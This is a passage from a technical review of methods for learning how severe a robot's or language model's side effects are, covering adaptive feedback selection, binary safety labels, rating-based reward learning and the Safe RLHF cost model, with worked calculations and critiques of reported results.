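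Annotated approval gives exactly the right penalties here because the designers also chose the numbers 5 and 10. An owner who thought the hard-floor vase was ten times as bad would give the same answers.

The penalty for a harmless action also matters, because the robot adds the penalty to the task cost with equal weights. The workshop paper lists this penalty as 1, while the later versions use 0. If each move has a task cost of 1 and the harmless label adds another 1, the total is 2 for a harmless move and 6 for one that breaks a carpet vase. The robot would then accept at most 2 extra moves to save the vase, compared with 5 if harmless actions had no penalty.

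### Where to ask

Anand and Saisubramanian call their method adaptive feedback selection. In each round it chooses which states to ask about and what kind of feedback to request.

It first groups states with similar features into clusters. In the vase task only three combinations of features occur, namely no vase, a vase on a carpet and a vase on a hard floor, so three clusters can separate them. The robot then asks more questions in the clusters where its predictions were most wrong. It measures the error in each state with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

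D(p‖q) = Σ p(l) · ln(p(l)/q(l)).

The sum runs over the three labels. p(l) is the share of the state's actions with label l after the latest feedback, and q(l) is the share the model predicted before that feedback.

The 2026 article gives an example with four actions. The model predicted that all four were harmless, so q = (1, 0, 0), and the person then disapproved of one, so p = (0.75, 0, 0.25). The term for severe damage divides 0.25 by zero, which makes the divergence infinite. A program therefore has to replace the zeros with a small number. With 0.01 for each, q becomes (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), and the divergence is

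0.75 · ln(0.75/0.98) + 0.25 · ln(0.25/0.01) ≈ −0.20 + 0.80 = 0.60.

The robot averages this over the states it asked about in each cluster, then divides the next round's questions among the clusters in proportion to the averages. If the averages are 0.6, 0.2 and 0 and the robot can ask about 10 states, it chooses 7, 2 and 1 from the respective clusters. Every cluster gets at least one question, so the robot is less likely to miss a rare kind of damage than if it chose states purely at random.

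However, the divergence treats the labels as unordered. Missing a mild effect scores the same 0.60 as missing a severe one. Predicting one severe action where the person reports a mild one scores about 0.81, so exaggerating the damage would count as a worse error than missing it. The 2026 calculation also counts labels without recording which action each belongs to. If the model predicts that moving left will break the vase, but moving right breaks it instead, the divergence is zero.

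The robot also compares its predictions with the labels it received, and those labels may differ from the true severity. After enough plain approval, a model that assigns 10 to every carpet vase would agree perfectly with its labels. In the 2026 article, the robot stops asking when divergence is low, so it could stop while its penalties are still wrong.

### Which kind of feedback to request

After choosing the states, the robot requests the format f with the highest value of

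ψ(f) / (V_f · C(f)) + √(ln t / (n_f + ε)).

ψ(f) is the probability that the person answers in that format, and C(f) is the cost of answering, in time or mental effort. V_f is the average divergence between the person's labels and the model's predictions after it has learned from them. The second term favours formats that the robot has rarely used: t is the number of the current round, n_f counts the answers received in format f, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

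The December 2024 paper and the 2026 article both call V_f the "information gain" and say that the robot maximises it. But V_f is in the denominator, so a larger value makes a format less attractive. In the earlier workshop paper, Anand and Saisubramanian call V_f the "information divergence", define information gain as its inverse, and state that a lower value is better. The formula is consistent with that original definition, and the later versions seem to have changed the name without changing the formula.

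Even with the original name, V_f is a doubtful measure of information. It is low when the model's predictions match the answers, which can happen because the answers were easy to predict. If a robot predicts that every action is harmless and asks mostly about harmless actions, the person will approve, V_f will be close to zero, and the robot will have learned almost nothing. Putting V_f in the numerator wouldn't help, because the robot would then favor formats whose answers it had failed to learn from. A better measure would compare the model's errors before and after each round.

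The workshop paper assumes a cost of 9 and a probability of 0.5 for plain approval, and a cost of 7 and a probability of 0.6 for annotated approval. Suppose that in round 20 V_f is 0.5 for both, and the robot has received 5 plain answers and 10 annotated ones. Plain approval scores 0.11 + 0.77 = 0.88 and annotated approval scores 0.17 + 0.55 = 0.72, so the robot requests plain approval, mainly because it has used that type less often.

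These assumed costs are implausible. An annotated answer contains everything in a plain answer plus a judgement of severity, so it should take at least as much effort. Yet at the listed costs, a budget of 400 covers about 57 rounds of annotated approval but 44 of plain approval. The effort of judging severity probably also varies from question to question, since a borderline case takes more thought than an obvious one, such as a shattered vase. Landolfi, Losey and Sadigh describe a way of choosing questions that accounts for how easily a person can answer each one, whereas adaptive feedback selection assigns each format a single fixed cost.

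### Damage and delay in four simulated tasks

The December 2024 paper tests the method on four tasks. In the navigation task, a robot damages grass by driving over it, mildly where the grass is dry and severely where there are puddles. In this task and the vase task, the layouts make some damage unavoidable. In the third task, a robot pushes a box through hazard zones but can prevent the damage by wrapping the box first, at a cost of 1. The fourth is the Atari game Freeway, in which a chicken crosses a road and every collision with a car counts as severe.

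A program simulated the feedback in the first three tasks, and Anand and Saisubramanian assumed that any answer the robot received was immediate and accurate. For Freeway they used recordings of people playing the game, including where the players looked.

They compared adaptive feedback selection with an oracle that knew the true penalties, a naive agent that considered only the task, and reward inference, an earlier method that chooses a feedback format according to how reliably the person answers. Adaptive feedback selection caused about as little damage as the best alternative, or less. For the vase task with unavoidable damage, the workshop paper gives counts detailed enough to calculate the total penalty.

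| Agent | Mild effects | Severe effects | Total penalty | Task cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 1.97 | 1.09 | 20.8 | 53.1 |
| Naive | 6.78 | 4.83 | 82.2 | 36.0 |
| Reward inference | 0.82 | 5.14 | 55.5 | 37.1 |
| Adaptive selection | 0.66 | 1.33 | 16.6 | 46.9 |

Reward inference roughly halved the number of side effects compared with the naive agent, but it reduced the penalty by only a third because most of the remaining effects were severe. Counting side effects alone would have made it look much better than it was.

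The adaptive agent did better than the oracle on both damage and task cost, which should be impossible if the oracle plans correctly with the true penalties. The standard errors are large (8.2 for the adaptive agent's task cost), so this may be chance. The results therefore can't show how close the learned penalties came to the true ones.

The baseline costs are the same in the December 2024 paper and the 2026 article, but the adaptive agent's costs changed. The 2026 article also leaves out Freeway.

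| Agent | Navigation | Vase | Push | Freeway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 51.4 | 54.5 | 44.6 | 3,760 |
| Naive | 36.1 | 36.0 | 39.8 | 61,661 |
| Reward inference | 40.1 | 37.4 | 42.2 | 71,717 |
| Adaptive selection, 2024 | 49.2 | 63.0 | 46.2 | 1,727 |
| Adaptive selection, 2026 | 64.8 | 52.7 | 48.3 | – |

The 2026 article concludes that the method reduces damage without substantially affecting task performance. This conclusion is reasonable for the push task, but in navigation the adaptive agent's cost was 79% above the naive agent's and 26% above the oracle's. The agent may have overestimated the penalty for dry grass. Only the annotated formats can produce the mild label, so a robot that mostly uses other formats will treat dry grass as severe and take longer detours than the damage warrants.

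Freeway has no such trade-off, because a collision moves the chicken back and this delays the task too. It also has only one level of severity, so it can't be used to test severity labels.

### Why the label made no difference

Plain and annotated approval performed similarly in every task where the December 2024 paper compared them, while corrections reduced damage with fewer samples. Anand and Saisubramanian don't explain why the severity label made so little difference, but the workshop paper reports how well the robot's model predicted each kind of damage. It uses the F1 score, which combines the share of the model's positive predictions that are right with the share of real cases the model finds. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 means the model found none of the real cases.

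| Task | Feedback | F1, none | F1, mild | F1, severe | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase, unavoidable | Approval | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 69.1% |
| | Annotated approval | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 69.1% |
| | Corrections | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 76.6% |
| | Annotated corrections | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 96.3% |
| Box pushing | Approval | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 61.6% |
| | Annotated approval | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 61.6% |
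| | Corrections | 0.94 | 0.00 | 0.42 | 70.5% |
| | Annotated corrections | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 92.3% |

Plain approval was bound to score zero on mild effects because the model never saw the "mild" label. Annotated approval also scored zero on them, even though it provides that label.

The box-pushing scores suggest why. With both kinds of approval, the model had an accuracy of 61.57% and an F1 score of 0.76 for "none", so it had apparently learned to predict no damage at all. A model that calls every action harmless finds all the harmless ones, and its accuracy equals their share of the test cases. If that share is 61.57%, its F1 score for "none" is 2 × 0.6157 / (1 + 0.6157) = 0.76. In the vase task, the model recognised some severe effects but no mild ones. If a model doesn't detect that breaking a carpet vase is a side effect, it makes no difference whether the person called it mild.

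The robot's initial labels may explain why annotation didn't help approval and why corrections needed fewer samples. In both 2024 versions, the robot starts by labeling every action in every state as harmless, then replaces these labels as it gets feedback. If the random forest also trains on the labels nobody has checked, they can outnumber the labels from feedback. Suppose a room has 10 states with a carpet vase and four actions in each, which gives 40 labels, all "none" at the start. If the person disapproves of every action the robot asks about, the robot needs 21 answers before most of the labels indicate damage. A correction relabels three actions at once, so 7 corrections would be enough. The 2026 article starts from random labels instead, which removes the bias towards "none" but adds noise.

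Choosing questions at random probably made the problem worse. Plain and annotated approval differ only when the person disapproves. If 5% of questions concern a damaging action, 400 questions produce only 20 severity labels, and the other 380 answers are identical in both formats.

The tasks were also simple. The vase task had only three combinations of features, so the label could add just one fact, that a broken vase is less serious on a carpet than on a hard floor. That limits the possible benefit, though it should also have made the fact easy to learn. There were only two levels of severity, one twice as bad as the other, so treating mild damage as severe leads to the wrong route only in certain layouts, as the earlier results with strict users showed. A wider range of severity would be a harder test for plain approval.

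Comparing corrections with and without severity labels is more informative, because the model did learn to detect damage from corrections. Adding the labels raised accuracy from 76.6% to 96.3% in the vase task and from 70.5% to 92.3% in box pushing. So severity labels can greatly improve the predicted penalties if the robot receives enough of them.

However, better predictions do not always lead to less damage. The adaptive method had an F1 score of zero for severe effects in box pushing, yet the robot using it caused no damage in the trials. Wrapping the box took one action and prevented both mild and severe damage, so the robot only had to learn that pushing an unwrapped box was worth avoiding.

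Anand and Saisubramanian needed significantly more samples to learn the severities when they combined plain and annotated approval. This may be because the two kinds of label contradict each other. For example, a vase on a carpet is labeled severe under plain disapproval but mild under annotated disapproval. A model trained on both would tend to predict whichever label was more common. It would be better to treat a plain disapproval as "mild or severe" until an annotated answer shows which it is.

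### Thirty people and a robot arm

The 2026 article tests the method on a physical robot arm that had to deliver a plush toy and a rigid white box without hitting objects on a table. Hitting a fragile object was a severe side effect with the box and a mild one with the toy. Hitting a sturdy object was mild with the box and harmless with the toy. The researchers set these levels themselves, so the study doesn't measure how bad the participants thought each collision was.

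Each of the 30 participants trained the robot with four methods: approving or disapproving of an action, correcting it, choosing the safer of two actions, and demonstrating a safe one. None of these methods let them label a collision as mild.

| Method | Mean penalty | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive selection | 3.83 | 1.21 |
| Reward inference | 5.00 | 0.00 |
| Adaptive selection, demonstrations only | 10.50 | 0.37 |
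| Adaptive selection, random states | 11.55 | 1.57 |

Choosing both the states and the format worked much better than choosing states at random or relying on demonstrations. The advantage over reward inference is less certain, because the difference of 1.17 is smaller than the adaptive method's standard error. Reward inference also gave the same penalty of 5 for every participant, equivalent to one mild collision. The adaptive method's standard error implies a standard deviation of about 6.6, so some participants' robots must have received penalties well above 5.

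Participants in the study also rated the workload of each format on a scale from 1 to 7. Plain approval averaged 2.11 and demonstrations 2.62, the only significant difference between formats. These ratings contradict the costs assumed in the 2024 workshop paper, which were highest for plain approval and lowest for demonstrations. Anand and Saisubramanian note that approval required the least effort but also conveyed limited information.

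Participants never gave annotated approval, so the study doesn't show how much effort a severity label adds or how consistently people would apply one. Researchers could test this directly by asking one group for plain approval and another for annotated approval of the same actions, and timing both groups. The test would also need routes where mistaking mild damage for severe changes the robot's choice, because otherwise even perfect labels would not reduce the damage.

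## Safe-or-unsafe labels, severity scores and ratings for whole runs

An owner who comes home to a dirty rug hasn't seen which push dirtied it, so they can judge only the whole run. Judging whole runs takes fewer answers than judging each action, but the learning method then has to infer which steps were responsible.

Take four runs of the box-pushing task, with severity again measured in the extra pushes that the owner would accept to prevent the damage.

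| Run | Damage | Harmful steps | Severity | Safe or unsafe | Severity score | Rating (3 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | 0 | 0 | Safe | None | 3 |
| B | Scraped wall | 6 | 3 | Unsafe | Mild | 2 |
| C | Dirty rug | 3 | 9 | Unsafe | Severe | 1 |
| D | Broken tap, flooded room | 1 | 90 | Unsafe | Severe | 0 |

The safe-or-unsafe label separates only run A from the others. The severity score also separates B from C and D, but it gives C and D the same score although D is ten times as bad. The rating puts all four in order. What the robot learns also depends on how a method turns these labels into numbers.

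### Inferring a cost from safe-or-unsafe labels

Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, infer a cost for each step from binary labels. They keep the task reward separate from this cost and limit the total cost of a run to a known maximum. An evaluator watches a run and marks it unsafe if any step is unsafe. For long runs, the evaluator can label shorter segments instead.

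Let p_t be the learned probability that step t is safe. A run is safe only if every step is, so for T steps

P(run is safe) = p₁ · p₂ · … · p_T.

The natural way to learn these probabilities is to minimise −ln P for runs labelled safe and −ln(1 − P) for runs labelled unsafe. This fails on long runs because P, the product of the steps' probabilities, becomes very small. If each of 500 steps has a 99% chance of being safe, P is below 1%. Chirra and colleagues found that the training gradients then vanished or exploded.

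They therefore replace the loss for an unsafe run with −Σ ln(1 − p_t), which in effect labels every step unsafe. Suppose an unsafe run has three steps with safety probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. The third step already explains the label, so the original loss is only 0.08. The replacement loss is 4.7, mostly because it also penalizes the high safety probabilities of the first two steps, which are probably harmless.

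A harmless step that appears in unsafe runs can still get a cost of 0 if it also appears in enough safe runs. With enough data, the learned probability for a step is the share of its appearances that were in safe runs, and the method assigns a cost of 1 if that share is below one half and 0 otherwise. If the robot goes through a doorway in 20 safe runs and 30 unsafe ones, the doorway gets a probability of 0.4 and a cost of 1, even if going through it never caused harm.

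If the evaluator makes no mistakes, a harmful step never appears in a run labelled safe, so every error in the learned cost is an overestimate. A robot that keeps the learned cost within the limit therefore also keeps the true cost within it, but may be too cautious. Chirra and colleagues suggest that these errors can persist, because a robot that avoids the doorway collects no further evidence about it.

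The method chooses runs for labelling by their novelty. A hash function groups similar states, and the evaluator sees a run only if enough of its states belong to groups that no labelled run has visited. The evaluator is therefore asked for fewer labels as the robot's behaviour settles down. In a comparison with about 2,000 labels per method, this worked better than choosing runs at random or choosing those on which the model was least certain. But novelty is unrelated to severity, so a run through a new harmless corridor is as likely to be sent for labelling as one that damages something new.

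A program simulated all the feedback. In seven tasks it labelled whole runs of 500 or 1,000 steps, and the average number of labels ranged from 647 to 4,170. At 30 seconds a run, 4,170 labels would take a person almost 35 hours. The robots mostly learned to avoid unsafe steps, with violations in under 2% of steps in the tasks with available figures. In one driving task, though, the learned agent's task score was 9.4, compared with 14.3 for the best agent that knew the true cost. Chirra and colleagues link the gap to exaggerated costs.

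### Why a count of unsafe steps is not a measure of harm

Suppose this method recovers the true 0/1 costs for the four runs. The total cost is then 0 for run A, 6 for B, 3 for C and 1 for D, which ranks the three damaging runs in reverse order of severity. With a limit of 3 per run, the robot may dirty the rug or flood the room but may not scrape the wall for six steps.

The limit controls how often the robot does something unsafe, because each unsafe step adds 1 to the total whatever its consequences. Some of the benchmark tasks are designed this way. In one, each step that a simulated cheetah takes above a set speed adds 1, however far above that speed it is.

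This doesn't matter when the limit is zero and a clean run is possible, because the robot has to choose run A. All seven tasks with whole-run labels used a limit of zero. In the four tasks with a higher limit, where the robot could take some unsafe steps to earn more reward, the program labelled every step separately because contact with the obstacles was too brief to infer from longer segments. The experiments therefore don't show how well whole-run labels work when some harm is allowed.

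Chirra and colleagues chose binary costs because, they argue, people find binary feedback more intuitive and give less consistent answers when asked for numbers. That is a reason to collect binary labels, but it doesn't make a count of them a measure of severity.

### When the tolerance is also unknown

People may not reject a run over one scrape. *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2025) assumes instead that a person rejects a run when its total harm exceeds some tolerance. The method is given neither the harm of each step nor the tolerance. An owner with a tolerance of 5 pushes would accept A and B and reject C and D.

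After each step of a run, their model estimates the probability that the run is still acceptable. Each step multiplies this probability by a factor between 0 and 1. If a step reduces it from 0.9 to 0.3, the factor is 1/3, and the step's penalty is −ln(1/3) ≈ 1.1. In the example, scraping the wall would have almost no penalty because it appears in accepted runs, while the push that breaks the tap would have a high one.

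These costs measure how strongly a step indicates rejection, though they aren't limited to 0 and 1. If the model predicts that the owner is equally likely to reject C and D, the two runs have the same total cost. Low and colleagues describe the learned values as surrogates that needn't match the hidden costs.

To achieve a chosen share of acceptable runs, which Low and colleagues set at 90%, the planner limits the average total cost to −ln 0.9, or 0.105. This limit is stricter than it may appear, because a run with a 1% chance of being acceptable has a cost of 4.6. The planner could therefore allow such runs at most 2.3% of the time, even if all the others had zero cost.

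Low and colleagues' method kept average harm within the hidden tolerance in all eight tasks of the main comparison. Chirra and colleagues' method, which was given the tolerance, exceeded it in one task and needed more labels in six. Low and colleagues also ran a small test in which a person labelled 100 runs for each training attempt. Their method again did better, but the person only had to report whether a simulated cheetah fell over within 150 steps, which requires no judgement about severity. They suggest ordinal severity levels for future work.

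### A controller that remembers the damage so far

Srivastava, Saisubramanian and colleagues had already used severity levels for whole runs in *Planning and Learning for Non-markovian Negative Side Effects Using Finite State Controllers* (2023). They study damage that depends on a sequence of actions. In their box-pushing task, dirtying up to 25% of a rug is mild and dirtying more is severe.

No fixed penalty per step reproduces this rule. Suppose the rug has four cells, and mild and severe damage deserve penalties of 5 and 10. A penalty of 5 per dirty cell works for one or two cells, but it gives 15 for three and 20 for four, when both, like two, are severe under the rule and should get 10.

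A finite state controller handles this with a small memory. It is always in one of a fixed number of nodes, and each step of the run can move it to another. For the four-cell rug, and a robot that never crosses the same cell twice, this controller is enough:

| Current node | Push over the rug | Other move | Goal reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | One dirty | Clean | End, "none" |
| One dirty | Several dirty | One dirty | End, "mild" |
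| Several dirty | Several dirty | Several dirty | End, "severe" |

When a run crosses two rug cells, the controller moves from "clean" to "one dirty" to "several dirty", and it outputs "severe" when the robot arrives. A designer has to choose the few features of each step that the controller receives, such as whether the robot is pushing the box over a rug. If these features don't show whether a cell is already dirty, the controller can't distinguish a second crossing of that cell from new damage.

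Nobody tells the learning algorithm what the nodes mean. It receives runs with a severity score at the end of each, and it has to infer the probability of moving from one node to another after each kind of step, and the probability of each score at the end. Srivastava and colleagues use expectation-maximisation, which alternates between two calculations:

1. With the current probabilities, estimate which node the controller was probably in at each step of each training run.
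2. Treat these estimates as counts and update the probabilities. If the estimates amount to 40 rug pushes from one node, 36 of which led to another, the new probability of that move is 0.9.

The updates never make the training data less probable, although the algorithm can settle on a solution that isn't the best one.

With 75 training runs of the box task, a four-node controller correctly predicted the severity of new runs 67% of the time, and an eight-node controller 91% of the time. The F1 score for severe damage rose from 0.45 to 0.83. In a driving task, where the car causes mild damage if it drives fast through puddles for more than a quarter of its route, a seven-node controller trained on 300 runs was 89% accurate. The severity scores followed the researchers' own rules, so these figures measure how well the controller recovers a known rule rather than how consistently people score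 runs.

### Planning with a separate limit for each severity

To plan, Srivastava and colleagues combine the robot's state with the controller's node, so the planner knows both where the robot is and how much damage it has done. They then solve

maximise task reward, subject to y(c) ≤ α_c for each severity c, and V* − V ≤ ζ.

Here y(c) is the expected discounted frequency of damage of severity c, and α_c is the user's limit on it. V* is the best possible task value, V is the value of the chosen policy, and ζ is the slack. The problem is a linear programme, which standard software can solve.

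Each severity has its own limit, so nobody has to decide how many mild effects equal a severe one. If the user allows any amount of mild damage but no severe damage, the robot may choose run B if it is faster than A, but not C or D. But if every route causes severe damage, a limit of zero rules out all of them. Once the user relaxes the limit, the robot chooses between the dirty rug and the flood by speed alone.

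In the earlier box-pushing experiments, the robot minimised damage within the slack. This planner instead maximises task reward within the limits on damage, so it doesn't use leftover slack to reduce damage further. The slack only determines whether the resulting loss of reward is acceptable.

Discounting loosens limits above zero. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Srivastava and colleagues use, a severity score given after 40 steps counts for only 67% of its value. A limit of 10% would then allow severe damage in about 15% of runs of that length.

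In the box task, the original policy caused severe damage in 95% of runs. The controller-based planner caused none with a slack of 20% or 25%, and found no solution at 15%. In the driving task, the planner avoided all damage at all three slack settings. The 2020 method from Saisubramanian and colleagues still caused damage in nearly every run, even with a perfect model of damage from single actions.

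Much of this difference probably comes from the older method's per-action slack rule, not the controller. In a small test with a total slack of 5, the robot could have prevented the damage by wrapping the box, which would have used all 5, but the rule allowed only 0.05 per step. The older method never wrapped the box, even when a single action caused the damage and the model was perfect.

The main results also don't show whether grading severity helps, because the limits for mild and severe damage were both zero, so the robot only had to distinguish damage from no damage. Srivastava and colleagues tried three combinations of limits in an additional experiment, but the robot again avoided all damage with the selected controllers.

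### Turning rating classes into numbers

The controller treats "mild" and "severe" as names, but a planner that adds up penalties needs numbers. *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2023) learns a numerical reward from ratings of short clips. A person puts each clip in one of n classes, such as "bad", "neutral" and "good". The method then fits a reward for each step so that each clip's total matches its class.

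White and colleagues rescale these totals so that the worst clip has 0 and the best has 1. For damage it is easier to reverse the scale and let x be a run's predicted penalty, from 0 for the least harmful run to 1 for the most harmful. Class i covers the interval from b_i to b_{i+1}, and the model's probability that a person chooses it is

Q_i(x) = exp(−k(x − b_i)(x − b_{i+1})) / Σ_j exp(−k(x − b_j)(x − b_{j+1})).

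The product (x − b_i)(x − b_{i+1}) is negative inside the interval and positive outside it, so the class that contains x gets the highest probability. The constant k reflects how consistent the person is.

For example, let "none" run from 0 to 0.2, "mild" from 0.2 to 0.6 and "severe" from 0.6 to 1, with k = 10. A run with a predicted penalty of 0.5 has a 10% probability of being rated "none", 62% of "mild" and 28% of "severe". If the person answers "severe", the loss is −ln 0.28 = 1.3, and training increases the run's predicted penalty.

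Only "mild" is most probable when x is roughly at the centre of its interval, although White and colleagues state that this is true of any class. In the example, the probability of "severe" is 83% at the centre of its interval and 96% at the far end. Training therefore tends to push all severe runs towards the maximum penalty, which makes it harder to distinguish serious damage from a disaster.

### How wide is "severe"?

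White and colleagues sort the runs by predicted penalty, then set the boundaries between classes so that each class contains as many runs as the person assigned to it.

Suppose an owner has rated ten runs, six as "none", three as "mild" and one as "severe", and the two highest predicted penalties are 0.3 and 1. The boundary of "severe" is halfway between them, at 0.65. If the owner then rates another run with a predicted penalty of 0.4 as "severe", the boundary moves to 0.35 and the width of "severe" grows from 0.35 to 0.65, although the owner may mean the same thing by the word.

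The method therefore estimates the interval that counts as "severe" from its own predictions and the number of runs in each class. Neither end of the interval is fixed. The upper end is the highest penalty in the data, so if a later run is ten times as bad as any before it, rescaling shrinks all the earlier penalties to a tenth of their former values. The scale still needs a weight that sets how much the penalty counts against the task reward.

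The four runs show how far the estimate can be from the true severity. Each run is the only one in its class, so each boundary is halfway between two neighbouring penalties. The table compares the true severities, divided by 90, with evenly spaced penalties.

| Run | True penalty | Its class interval | Even penalty | Its class interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 to 0.02 | 0 | 0 to 0.17 |
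| B | 0.03 | 0.02 to 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.17 to 0.50 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.07 to 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.50 to 0.83 |
| D | 1 | 0.55 to 1 | 1 | 0.83 to 1 |

Both sets of penalties put every run in the right class. With k = 10, though, the total loss is 3.0 for the true penalties and 1.9 for the even ones, so training would lead to the wrong set. With k = 1, both losses are about 4.7, so the ratings barely distinguish the two sets.

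The difference matters when the robot faces a risk. Suppose it can either dirty the rug for certain or take a route with a 50% chance of flooding the room. With the even penalties, dirtying the rug has a penalty of 0.67 and the risky route has an expected penalty of 0.5, so the robot takes the risky route. But the owner considers dirtying the rug as bad as 9 pushes and the risky route as bad as 45.

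### How many classes people can use

More classes should narrow the intervals, but they also make rating harder. One of the researchers rated clips of a simulated cheetah using between two and eight classes, and the cheetah learned better with three to seven than with two or eight. White and colleagues suggest that too many classes are hard to define clearly. The evidence is thin because it comes from one expert and three training runs for each number of classes.

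With simulated ratings, using more rating classes helped a walking robot learn but made a four-legged robot learn less well. A program gave these ratings, so fatigue or confusion can't explain the decline. White and colleagues suspect the cause was the evenly spaced boundaries they used to generate the ratings.

Their study with 20 non-expert participants used only two classes, "good" and "bad", so it didn't test graded ratings. It compared rating one clip with choosing the better of two. Participants gave about 14 ratings a minute but 8.7 comparisons, and they found rating less demanding. The robots learned about as well from ratings as from comparisons, or better. All the clips showed robots trying to run, swim or do a backflip, so the ratings measured performance, not damage.

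### Keeping only the order

Follow-up studies have concentrated on the boundaries and on how much numerical meaning a rating should have. In *Performance Optimization of Ratings-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Rose, White and colleagues (2025) found that changing a simulated rater's standards changed the results. They recommend a k of about 1, though the best value differed between tasks. They also propose a formula based on the squared distance from the centre of each class, which gave steadier results. This formula is mathematically identical to the original when all classes are equally wide.

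*Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* (2025) objects that the original loss ignores the order of the classes, and adds a regression that treats ratings as numbers. The criticism seems overstated, because White and colleagues' formula arranges the classes along one line. In the three-class example, if the model predicts a penalty of 0.1, a "mild" answer gives a loss of 1.0 and a "severe" answer gives a loss of 5.0. Regression on the rating numbers would also assume equal steps between classes, the same error as in the even penalties above.

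*Human-Inspired Multi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the ratings to train the policy directly as well as to fit a reward. It steers the policy further from low-rated behaviour than from high-rated behaviour, but it doesn't establish how bad the behaviour in each grade is.

By contrast, *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) uses only the order of the ratings. Its method, R4, repeatedly draws one run from each class and ranks the runs by predicted reward. The loss is the average squared difference between the ranks and the ratings. Swapping B and C in the example would give a loss of (1 + 1)/4 = 0.5, and swapping A and D would give (9 + 9)/4 = 4.5.

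The true and even penalties both rank the runs correctly, so they have a loss of zero. Kharyal and colleagues prove that, if raters make no errors and the ranking is exact, R4's solutions are precisely the reward functions that put the classes in the right order. White and colleagues' loss can exclude the person's actual reward function, as it does in the example with k = 10, whereas R4 keeps it along with every other function that gives the same order. The ratings don't determine which of these functions is correct.

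Eight people tested R4 by rating clips of two simulated robots. They could choose how many classes to use, and they used between 4 and 12. Some put only one clip in a class, and in White and colleagues' method that clip alone would determine the class's position. Robots trained with R4 learned faster and performed better than those trained with the older method. Participants often gave different ratings to clips that scored similarly on the simulator's reward, which suggests that simulated raters leave out part of what people judge.

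## Safety labels and severity levels in language-model training

People who rate a language model's answers also judge each answer as a whole, and an answer can be both useful and harmful. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. An answer that complies is more helpful in the narrow sense of doing what the user asked, while one that refuses and mentions the legal risks is safer. If developers reward only helpfulness, harm is a side effect that the reward does not penalize.

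The comparison with a robot is loose. The harm isn't strictly a side effect, because the user asks for the harmful content, whereas a robot's owner never asks for a dirty rug. The people who label the answers are usually neither the user nor the potential victim. The amount of damage also depends on whether someone acts on the answer. A model can nearly always avoid harm by refusing, so the question is mostly how much helpfulness to give up.

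### Separate labels for help and harm

Developers commonly train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People choose the better of two answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the developers train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. As with preferences about robots, a single choice of the better answer combines judgments about how helpful and how harmful the answers are.

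Dai and colleagues at Peking University asked crowdworkers to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. The crowdworkers first marked each answer as safe or unsafe. An answer was safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as hate speech, privacy violation and financial crime. They then compared two answers to the same prompt twice, once for each quality.

Crowdworkers agreed with each other somewhat more often when they judged helpfulness and safety separately (69.0% and 66.5% of the time) than when they gave one overall preference (61.7%). These rates are still modest, since two people choosing at random between two answers would agree half the time. *BeaverTails* (2023), which describes a related dataset, gives another reason for separate labels. Its learned reward for helpfulness had no significant correlation with the safe-or-unsafe label, so a model trained on that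 reward alone would learn little about harm.

### A cost with a fixed zero

From the harm labels, Dai and colleagues trained a cost model, which gives each answer a number C that is higher for more harmful answers. Suppose people judged answer A more harmful than answer B. Let s be +1 for an answer marked unsafe and −1 for one marked safe, and let σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). The loss for this pair is

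L = −ln σ(C_A − C_B) − ln σ(s_A · C_A) − ln σ(s_B · C_B).

The comparison determines the first term and the safety labels determine the other two. The table shows the loss for three possible pairs of costs when people marked both answers unsafe.

| Cost of A | Cost of B | Comparison term | Sign terms | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.13 | 1.63 | 1.75 |
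| 1 | 3 | 2.13 | 0.36 | 2.49 |

The comparisons determine the order of the answers by cost, and the labels determine where zero is. Subtracting 2 from both costs (second row) doesn't change the comparison term, which depends only on their difference. But the sign terms rise, because B now has a negative cost although people called it unsafe. Swapping the costs (third row) leaves the sign terms unchanged but contradicts the comparison.

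Dai and colleagues explain the sign terms with an imaginary answer that lies on the border between safe and unsafe and has a cost of zero. Marking a real answer unsafe means judging it more harmful than the imaginary one. This is the same as the threshold model with noise, with C equal to (h − τ)/n. An answer with a cost of zero is therefore at the limit of what people accept and may still be harmful.

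As in that model, unanimous judgements don't show how far apart two answers are. Dai and colleagues added a small penalty on large scores in the last two of their three training rounds, which limits the gap between the answers' scores but doesn't make it a measure of severity.

Even so, the comparisons were useful. When the researchers replaced the cost model with the output of a classifier that predicted only whether an answer was safe, training improved harmlessness much less. This is fairly direct evidence that yes-or-no labels omit information a model can use. However, OpenAI's GPT-4 judged the results, and the test doesn't show whether the extra information concerned very severe harm or finer distinctions near the border.

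### A weight that adjusts itself

The next step was to train the language model to be as helpful as possible while keeping its average cost within a limit. Dai and colleagues used a Lagrange multiplier λ, which acts as the weight on the cost. Leaving out terms that keep the model close to its starting point, training maximises the average of

reward − λ · cost.

After each round of updates to the language model, they also update the weight:

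ln λ_new = ln λ + α · λ · (average cost − limit).

The step size α sets how quickly the weight changes. The weight rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls when it is below. Because the update applies to the logarithm, λ stays positive.

In their last round of training, Dai and colleagues started with λ = 1 and used α = 0.04 and a limit of −3. Two updates with invented average costs would go as follows:

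1. The average cost is −1, which is 2 above the limit. The new ln λ is 0 + 0.04 × 1 × 2 = 0.08, so λ rises to about 1.08.
2. The model becomes more cautious and the average cost falls to −4, which is 1 below the limit. The new ln λ is 0.08 − 0.04 × 1.08 × 1 = 0.037, so λ falls to about 1.04.

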